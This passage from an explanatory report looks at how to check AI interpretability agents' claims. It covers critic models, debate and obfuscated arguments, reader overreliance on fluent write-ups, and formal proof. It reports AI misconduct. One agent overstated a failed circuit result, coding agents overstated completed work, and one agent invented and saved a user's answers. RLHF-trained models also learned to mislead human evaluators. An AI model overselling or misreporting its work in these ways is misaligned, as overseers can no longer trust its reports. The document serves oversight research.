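Debate was also less accurate than direct access to the evidence. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The reader of a circuit report usually has access to the code and the model, and lacks only the time to go through everything. A critic helps that reader most by pointing out which evidence to look at.

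### Critics of interpretability work

More recent studies have tested critics on interpretability research itself. Bai and colleagues' evaluator, MechEvalAgent, found 77% of the failures that experts had found, close to the 80% in the example above. Even if every additional failure it reported was a false alarm, 57% of its reports would have been right, compared with 31% in the example. But some of its checks concern only code quality, so its success rate on claims about mechanisms could be quite different.

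MechEvalAgent's explanations were often specific enough to check quickly. When one research agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent pointed out that removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. A reader can check that objection by looking up two numbers. The human judge had written only that the justification was insufficient, so a reader would have to work out the reasons for that objection.

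Explanations can also help people spot false alarms. MechEvalAgent sometimes marked code as redundant even though its own explanation described the code as a fix for an earlier error, which its instructions didn't count as redundancy. A person could dismiss such a flag in seconds by reading the explanation, but would have to open the code if they saw only the word "fail".

Goodfire has used three kinds of language-model critic in its interpretability research. One reviews an experiment after it ends. Another watches the agent work and intervenes if the agent takes a shortcut, such as inventing data, so that later steps don't depend on it. The third answers a researcher's questions about a session in progress. In one such case, GPT-5 read the record of Claude Sonnet 4's work and found an error in its experiment code. Goodfire gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often critics catch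 such errors.

A model seems to judge explanations better when it has the right answer to compare them with. Khan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score HyVE's descriptions of components against reference descriptions, and agreement with human raters was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa. Agreement was much lower on HyVE's experiment plans, which the models had to score without a reference answer, as a model checking a new mechanism claim would have to do.

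### Biased and lenient critics

Language models can be biased toward their own writing, and a model that criticizes its own report may overrate its reasoning. Khan and colleagues tried to limit this bias by having models from two companies score each explanation and keeping the lower score, so that one inflated score couldn't raise the result.

Under the same rule, a person using two critics examines any claim that either one flags. Suppose each critic misses 20% of false claims and flags 20% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would flag 9.6 of the 10 false claims and 32.4 of the 90 sound ones. The person would examine 42 claims instead of 26 and find 1.6 more errors. Sixteen extra claims drawn at random from those the first critic didn't flag would contain only 0.4 errors on average, so the second critic is worth having. In practice, different models often make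 the same mistakes, so adding the second critic would probably catch fewer than 1.6 more errors.

Experiments offer some protection against self-preference. Once the critic has written down its predictions, the result of a copying test doesn't depend on who wrote the report. The bias can still affect which claims the critic tests and how it describes an ambiguous result.

An experiment gives less protection against blind spots that both models share, because the critic can't test a rival explanation that it doesn't generate. A person who knows the field can help by supplying a list of rival explanations, and can reuse much of that list for other reports.

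Critics may also tend to avoid negative verdicts, as MechEvalAgent did in ambiguous cases. One remedy is to ask the critic for the report's weakest claim instead of asking whether the report is sound. Saunders and colleagues' model had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and a separate score estimated whether the critique was good. Requiring a critique prevents the critic from approving everything, but it inevitably produces false alarms, so the reader needs the score to decide which critiques to read first.

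The opposite bias is just as unhelpful. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' internal reviewer rejected every draft, so the agents couldn't use its verdicts to identify a draft that was good enough.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

A critic may know that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

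Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can prove that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and argue that there are no prime factors below X and none above it, so there are none. At least one of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which is false could also find the factors, and nobody has done that. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. In the physics debates, they couldn't find a reliable difference between the two kinds of argument.

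The dishonest debater builds such an argument one step at a time. They choose a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They then defend that claim the same way. After many steps, the argument rests on plausible statements, some of them false, and the debater doesn't know which.

Spot-checks do little to catch a single false step in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one false step would ruin it. A critic that tests 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the false step if there is one. If a reader first gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, finding no error in those 20 steps would raise that only to 53%. If it took at least 20 false steps to ruin the argument, the same result would raise it to about 90%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument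 only if it is small enough or robust enough for a random search to expose its flaws, but they had no general solution.

Mechanism claims have one advantage over the physics arguments, because a checker can test the conclusion as well as the steps. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test showed that the name circuit left something out, though it didn't locate the omission. But such a test can miss a flaw, and there may be no single test that covers a whole verbal account of what each head does.

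Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which makes the author responsible for resolving the uncertainty. The author, called the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout. The prover can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable, so the argument fails.

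Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a false argument without needing much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The method therefore rejects correct arguments that can't be made stable. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

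Small changes in the estimate for each link can greatly change how likely a circuit explanation seems to be true. Suppose an explanation has 12 links and fails if any one is false. If each link has an independent 99% chance of being true, the explanation has an 89% chance. At 95% per link, it has a 54% chance. An agent could make the conclusion depend less on any one estimate by supplying overlapping evidence, such as an intervention that tests several links together.

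### Measuring a critic before relying on it

MechEvalAgent and HyVE study interpretability directly, but neither measured whether a critic reduces the hours a person needs to judge a mechanism claim. The evidence that critics help people find errors comes from summaries and short programs. The evidence that debate helps comes from reading comprehension, and the work on obfuscated arguments comes from physics questions and complexity theory. Any of these results could differ for disputes about the role of an attention head.

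Tan argues that automated interpretability won't advance the field unless evaluation also becomes partly automatic, and that the tools to evaluate the evaluating agents don't yet exist. Until they do, a team can roughly measure how well its own critic works by planting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did with code. The team takes a report whose claims people have already checked and makes 20 of them false, for example by swapping the roles of two heads or misstating what an ablation removed. It then counts how many of the false claims the critic flags. The share of unchanged claims that the critic flags is its false-alarm rate. Small networks built from known programs suit this test because the correct explanation is known for certain.

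Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the critic's success rate. If it finds 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. At the lower end, the critic would miss more than four of the 10 false claims in the earlier example. Planted errors can also differ from the ones agents make. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. A team should therefore add real errors from its agents' reports to the test as it finds them.

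## Do fluent reports make readers check less?

In the study by Bai and colleagues, an agent assigned to replicate the name circuit in GPT-2 small wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its own test gave the circuit a score of −4.2%. The score is the share of the full model's lead for the right name that the circuit kept. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. The negative score means the agent's circuit favored the wrong name on average. If the full model's lead was 3.56, as in the original study, the circuit put the wrong name ahead by about 0.15, or odds of 1.16 to 1.

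The score is so close to zero that it could be negative by chance, and the agent gave no error bars. A circuit that fails its main test isn't strong support for any claim, but the failure doesn't prove that the agent picked the wrong heads, since Miller and colleagues also got scores below 0% from the published circuit under some choices of ablation.

Someone who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it. The agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, and its conclusion agreed with a well-known paper that Bai and colleagues suspect the agent had memorized. MechEvalAgent failed the report on four of five consistency items and cited the −4.2%. The human judge also objected, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient. *MechEvalAgent*, the earlier paper on the tool, describes the same problem more generally. Research agents can use words such as "ablation"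 and "causality" but can't always carry out the procedures those words refer to, and some claimed causal validation after running non-causal checks.

### How researchers measure overreliance

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can count one part of this, called overreliance, which is how often people accept wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own. To measure it, researchers need a task with known answers, one group that works alone, and another that receives advice, some of it wrong.

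Suppose readers judge claims about attention heads, and half of the claims are false. Some readers see only the raw results, and others also see an agent's write-up.

| | Raw results only | With the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 60% | 90% |
| False claims accepted | 20% | 50% |
| Correct judgments overall | 70% | 70% |

In this made-up example, overall accuracy stays the same while readers accept two and a half times as many false claims. A study that reported only accuracy would not show the overreliance.

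Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a similar trade-off in real data in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI suggesting an answer to each item. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions), and paid bonuses that nobody could earn in full just by copying the AI. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

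On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's suggested answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. The last two figures don't differ significantly. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

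The law questions come closest to a written report, because their explanations were short arguments in ordinary prose. Bansal and colleagues condensed the explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. In one version of the experiment, 63% of participants who saw these arguments called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy was practically the same. Readers' belief that a write-up helped them is therefore weak evidence that it made them more accurate.

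### Readers who know the field

The participants in that experiment were not specialists, and they spent about a minute on each law question. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied data scientists, whose training is closer to that of circuit-report readers. It covered two tools that explain a model's predictions by showing how much each input contributes. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed 197. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several other studies, of both practitioners and lay users, that reported similar findings.

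Experts in machine learning can evidently still misread an explanation. But the data scientists were looking at charts about a model's inputs, so the study doesn't show how often an expert would accept a false written claim about an attention head.

Two studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence about expert readers. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, reviewers took days and rejected both agent-written papers. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, reviewers approved more changes without comment as AI-written code increased. Experts can resist a polished paper when they have days to examine it, but they may approve work with little scrutiny when they have only minutes. Neither study measured overreliance, because neither compared readers who saw a write-up with readers who didn't.

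### More convincing without being more correct

Language model training may add to the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, training rewards both.

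Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make a model deceptive, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages, at three minutes per answer, and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge programs, at 10 minutes per program. The students could write their own tests and run the code. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

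| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' answers became barely more correct. On the reading task, readers accepted more than half of the wrong answers after the models were trained, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

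The readers and students checked as much as before but caught fewer errors. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs could pass the few simple tests that students typically wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the student's own tests, even though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so students had to rely on testing instead of reading. On the reading task, its invented evidence was more believable and it contradicted itself less. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

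Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to circuit reports. The models were small by today's standards, at about seven billion parameters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so three minutes was too short to read one in full. The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests because the students relied on tests of that kind. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

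An interpretability agent trained in a similar way could learn to produce circuits that pass whatever test readers usually run. For example, if readers usually check faithfulness on a few standard sentences, training would reward the agent for doing well on those sentences whether or not its account of the heads is right. None of these studies tested for this, but the possibility is a reason to vary the checks.

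### How often agents oversell their work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organization Transluce, estimated that coding agents overstated what they had done in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' real sessions. The rate was 5.7% in 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

A session counted if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more successful, complete or verified than the evidence in the session showed, and the agent could easily have been accurate. The agent didn't have to intend to mislead. A session could count if the agent stated unchecked claims as certain, left out errors it had seen, or claimed to have done work it hadn't. The −4.2% report would probably qualify, because the failed result was in the agent's own output.

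The cases vary widely in seriousness. In a borderline one, an agent listed a website's sidebar link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the linked page, which was behind a login. In a severe one, a broken tool returned 16 empty replies to questions meant for the user, and the agent invented answers and saved them as the user's decisions. Severe cases accounted for 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

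These are the shares of sessions with at least one misleading statement, even if it concerned a side issue or the agent corrected it later. The 34.7% therefore can't be used as the share of false claims in a sampling calculation. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written rules. People spot-checked its verdicts, and a second model challenged those it had marked severe, so the less serious cases received less scrutiny.

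The sixfold gap between the two collections could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Transluce warns against comparing models on this data because each model handled different sessions. The task may matter a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, whose post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* inspired the study, writes that he probably sees more of this behavior than most users because he often gives agents work that is difficult or hard to check. Interpretability researchers may also see more of it, since their work is often both difficult and hard to check.

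### What readers can do about it

The studies above give only indirect evidence for most remedies. The times below are rough assumptions for a report with eight key claims.

| Remedy | Evidence in these studies | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers before the prose | None tested it | Almost none |
| Write down a prediction first | None tested it | 16 minutes, at two per claim |
| Plant errors in the report | Indirect: people may rely less on an AI after seeing clear mistakes | 75 minutes for five errors, plus preparation |
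| Include failed experiments and contrary evidence | Indirect: people agreed less with an unsure AI when they saw both sides | Perhaps 30 minutes of reading |
| Make each check quicker | Indirect, from two studies | Saves time once someone has set it up |

Reading the numbers first takes so little effort that it is worth doing even without proof that it helps. A reader who saw −4.2% before the words "strongly supports" would at least ask how the two fit together. This doesn't help if the reader can't tell a good score from a bad one, so it is also useful to write down a prediction beforehand. Someone who has written "a working circuit should keep at least 80% of the lead" will find it harder to excuse a negative score. Writing the prediction also shows when a reader doesn't understand the metric well enough to judge the claim.

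Planting errors in reports can test a critic, and it can also measure how much a reader misses. Planting fifty errors across ten reports would take 12.5 hours at 15 minutes per error, and someone would have to remove them before anyone else used the reports.

Wen and colleagues' test of a detector that reads a model's internal states gives another reason not to rely on planted errors alone. The detector was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on errors from their own approval-trained model. A reader who is good at finding planted errors could likewise do poorly on errors that nobody planted.

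Listing failed experiments is easier for agents than for people, who usually leave failures out when they publish. *MechEvalAgent* proposes that agents hand over the whole history of their work, including failed attempts and changes of plan, but doesn't test how this affects readers. In a comparable experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for the AI's second-choice answer as well as its suggested one when the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to follow the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A list of failed experiments might likewise make readers more suspicious without helping them find the right answer, so it will probably work best if they can also run a decisive test.

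A shorter report might do as well as a longer one, since people who saw only the AI's confidence were as accurate as those who also saw explanations. But the confidence has to be trustworthy. Bansal and colleagues found that the raw confidence scores in their review tasks were unreliable and had to correct them using examples with known answers. An agent's statement that it is 95% sure needs a similar check against known answers.

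### Does cheaper checking reduce overreliance?

People have less reason to accept a claim on faith if they can check it in a minute. Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews fit this idea. When the AI was wrong, its explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% on book reviews but lowered it on the other two tasks. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that most people could spot on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

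Wen and colleagues' programming results point the same way. The untrained model split its code into separate functions, so students could find a faulty one by reading. The trained model's code was harder to read, and students accepted more of its errors. The evidence is suggestive at best, because neither comparison isolates the effort of checking: the book reviews differed from the other tasks in several ways, and training changed more than readability.

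A team can make checking easier without waiting for better evidence. Next to each key claim, the report can show the result, the threshold set in advance and a link to the logged output. For the name circuit, that line might read "lead kept: −4.2%; required: at least 80%". As with the log, software rather than the agent should fill in the number.

### An experiment on circuit reports

None of these studies measured how often readers accept false claims in a circuit report because an agent wrote it well. A team could measure this with small networks built from known programs, where the right explanation is certain. Agents would analyze the networks and write reports, and the team would pick out true and false claims from them. If the agents made enough mistakes of their own, using those would avoid the weakness of planted errors.

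Suppose 24 interpretability researchers each judge 16 claims, half of them false, at 15 minutes per claim. For half the claims they see only the code, logs and results, and for the rest they also see the agent's prose. Each researcher sees a claim once, and the team swaps the two versions between researchers. The study would take 96 expert hours, less than the 150 hours of human work in Wen and colleagues' study, and produce 96 judgments of false claims in each version. If the judgments were independent, that would be about enough to detect a rise in acceptance of false claims from 40% to 60% with 80% probability. But a generally trusting researcher will accept many claims, which makes that researcher's judgments related, so the study could need more of them.

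A third version, with the same facts in clumsy and hesitant prose, would show whether fluency itself causes the difference. It would add eight claims per researcher and raise the total to 144 hours. The team should also record how long each researcher spends and which files they open. If researchers open fewer logs when they read the polished prose, fluent writing makes them check less. If they open just as many but still accept more false claims, telling them to check harder won't help, and they will need different tests.

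## What can computer-assisted proofs teach about trusting machine results?

Some programs check every step of an argument by fixed rules, so good prose has no effect on the result. Mathematicians turned to such programs after computers had produced proofs too long for anyone to read. People had to do a lot of work before they could trust these long proofs, as with the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture.

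### The four-color theorem

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to give neighboring countries different colors on any flat map. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was coloring a map of the counties of England.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. They showed by hand that it must contain at least one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest such map, so no such map exists. The computer's part took more than 1,000 hours and covered about a billion cases. The part done by hand covered about 10,000 cases.

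Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check this proof and soon gave up. In 1997 they published a shorter proof instead, with 633 arrangements. It still needed a computer, so readers had to trust the programs or write their own.

Georges Gonthier dealt with that problem in 2005. Over several years, he had translated the whole argument, both the mathematical text and the programs, into a form that a program called Coq could check. The translation reduced the argument to a very long series of simple deductions.

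### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. It combined a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code (*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, 2009).

The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. The full proof didn't appear in print until 2006.

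In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a proof of the Kepler conjecture that a computer could check completely. He expected it to take about 20 person-years. The project finished in 2014, and its paper has 22 authors. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that one processor can check the main statement in about five hours. That statement depends on three heavy calculations, one of which took about 5,000 processor-hours to check.

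Flyspeck may well have taken more work than the refereeing did. But the team did it once, and anyone with enough computer time can now repeat the check without understanding the geometry.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

In a formal proof, every step follows one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows a step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". A proof assistant is a program that helps people write such proofs and checks them. In the usual design, only a small core of the program, called the kernel, can certify a theorem. Steps can come from people, AI agents or the rest of the program, and can even be guesses, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules.

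Readers therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the author. The kernel of HOL Light, the main proof assistant in Flyspeck, has fewer than 500 lines of code, according to Georgia Standards' classroom handout *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*. A person can read all of it, and HOL Light's creator, John Harrison, has also checked it with other proof checkers.

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, another proof assistant, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like the one in a textbook but means something else. A theorem can also be true but useless because nothing meets its conditions, as with any claim about "every whole number that is both even and odd."

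People also have to decide whether the checker and its assumptions are sound. An author can add an unproved assumption, called an axiom, and derive the theorem from it. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can spot an extra one quickly. Flyspeck used two proof assistants, so someone also had to make sure that a result from one had the same meaning in the other.

Reading theorem statements usually takes far less time than reading their proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with formal proofs in a 249-page document. The company noze pointed out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that a reader has only 12 formal statements to check.

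### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 groups of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that 300 main results, or about 42%, have Lean proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

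Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. More than 400 manuscripts have no Lean proof, and the three withdrawn ones are less than 1% of these. But that figure includes only serious errors that someone found within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher.

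OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

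The results with Lean proofs still needed someone to check that their formal statements matched the original problems. As of 10 October 2026, nobody had confirmed this, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The check may not take long for the best-known result. Its manuscript uses 199 pages to narrow down where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero, but the formal statement has only nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. A mathematician who is satisfied that those nine lines state the problem correctly therefore has good reason to believe the result without reading the manuscript.

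But a Lean proof may not match the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If he is right, the theorem is true, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the argument that people read. An interpretability report has a similar fault when its prose describes an ablation that the code never ran.

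Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect a theorem that Lean has checked, because a valid proof found on the 4,000th attempt is as good as one found on the first, unlike an experimental result picked from many attempts. For the unformalized manuscripts, a record of failures that includes incorrect proofs the model labeled correct would help readers judge how often the model makes mistakes.

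### Formalization gets cheaper

AI agents have greatly reduced the human labor that formalization takes.

| Theorem | Effort to formalize it |
|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, 2003–2014 | About 20 person-years, by Hales's early estimate |
| Navier–Stokes solution, September 2026 | 17 hours, after 88 hours to find it |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 11 days for a group of AI agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November 2026 | 30 hours for AI agents |

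The Navier–Stokes times come from OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By that account, formalizing and verifying the solution took about a fifth as long as finding it. The times for Fermat's Last Theorem come from Anthropic, which already had a human proof to translate. The 2026 figures measure elapsed time with many agents working, so they aren't directly comparable with person-years.

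Fast formalization can be poor. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the work was full of errors. Experts did accept Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has about 13 million lines of code. Formalization can also uncover mistakes that people missed. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing another large proof.

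### How far the precedent carries over

Some claims in an agent's report are precise enough to prove formally, but a proof may add little. For example, "on these 500 prompts, the circuit keeps at least 80% of the lead" is a mathematical statement, because the weights of GPT-2 small are fixed numbers, but a team can settle it by running the 500 prompts.

A proof would be more useful when a claim covers too many inputs to run. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which can form about 10^70 sequences of 15 tokens. To prove that a circuit works on every sentence in which one person gives something to another, someone would first have to define which sequences count as such sentences. That is a question about English, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

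"Head 9.9 copies names" is vaguer still. One formal version is that the head passes Wang and colleagues' copying test, which requires the right name to rank in the top five, on each of 500 listed names. Another researcher might choose different names or require the right name to rank first, and a proof of one version wouldn't settle the other. The Kepler conjecture was clearly stated centuries before anyone proved it, but an interpretability agent often writes its claim after seeing the evidence, so the statement itself needs more scrutiny.

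Mathematicians can accept a theorem without understanding why it is true. More than 20 years after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas wrote that the four-color theorem was "not yet fully understood". Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one of OpenAI's papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The theorem in that paper could still be true and useful. But the main purpose of describing a mechanism is to help people understand it, so a description nobody can follow would fail even if it came with a formal proof.

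### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross and colleagues connected proof to understanding more directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate those transformers are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways to judge explanations, describes the method as a verifier program V that takes the model's weights θ and an explanation E:

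V(θ, E) = a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy

The verifier has to give a valid bound even when the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation can then produce a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0% accurate", but never a false one. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the explanation, just as they don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof that a proof assistant's kernel has checked.

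In the Max-of-K task, the models read K numbers and output the largest. If K is 4 and there are 64 possible numbers, someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can still prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The result is exact, but the proof is very long, where length means the amount of computation needed to verify it.

Now suppose a researcher finds that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. The proof can use this to cover many lists at once. In a simplified example, take all the lists with a given largest number and a given last number. If the attention score of every smaller number is at least 4 points below that of the largest, the largest number receives at least

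e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 3) = 94.8%

of the attention, whatever the other numbers are. Suppose that full attention to the largest number would put it 10 points ahead of any rival, and full attention to another number would put it at most 20 points behind. Its final lead is then at least

0.948 × 10 − 0.052 × 20 = 8.4 points

so the model is right on every list in the group. There are at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 groups, and each needs only a short calculation, so the proof is far shorter than one that runs 16.8 million lists.

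The shortcut lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. If two attention scores are too close for the calculation to guarantee a correct answer for a list, the proof has to count that list as an error, even if the model gets it right. A more faithful explanation can recover some of these lists. A good explanation gives a strong guarantee with little computation, so proof length and the strength of the guarantee have to be judged together.

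Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies on 151 models, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head writes to the output, and their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the models.

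The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is "compounding structureless errors." An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the leftover differences follow no known pattern. A worst-case proof must cover the case where they all push the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 100 such differences, each moving a score up or down by 1 point. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 10 points, but the proof has to allow for 100. In a model with many layers, the errors from one layer also feed into the next.

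In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to other small networks, which had one hidden layer and had learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, which suggests that they left out something important. Because there are only 14,400 possible inputs, the proofs saved little computing, but they were a valuable test of the explanations. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and far more possible inputs.

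### Should interpretability aim for proof?

Faster formalization makes proof a more plausible goal for interpretability. If agents can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a team could ask its agent for a precise claim and a guaranteed bound along with the explanation. Even a failed attempt might show which part of the explanation is too vague. But faster agents don't solve the problem of compounding errors, which comes from planning for the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of typical behaviour might work better. Those estimates would be easier to obtain but would lack the certainty of a formal proof.

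Empirical scientists work without such certainty. *The Legibility Problem*, published by Asimov Press, points out that millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Clinical trials can show that a drug works without establishing its mechanism. Successful predictions on new prompts and repeated tests by different teams could likewise support a circuit claim. For example, Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a second "Mary" would cause errors in GPT-2 small.

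The comparison with drug trials is less reassuring when people want to know how a model will behave in situations they can't test. Trials enroll patients similar to those who will take the drug, but a test on ordinary prompts may reveal little about how the model handles very different ones. A proof could cover the untested cases, but only if someone could define them and the proof could handle the model's size. Neither condition holds for most claims about language models, so testing is more realistic for now.

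Teams can still borrow the idea of a small checker. For a claim that 26 heads suffice, they could write a short program that takes the agent's list of heads, runs the model on prompts the agent hasn't seen, and returns the faithfulness score. The agent could find the heads by any method. To accept that score, readers would have to trust the short program and the choice of prompts, but not the agent's code.

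## What is still taken on trust after these checks?

A short program can confirm a circuit's score without relying on the agent that found it. Other questions, such as what each head does and which experiments the agent left out, need other kinds of checks, all of which miss some errors. Residual trust is what a reader must still take on the agent's word after these checks.

### Which check catches which error

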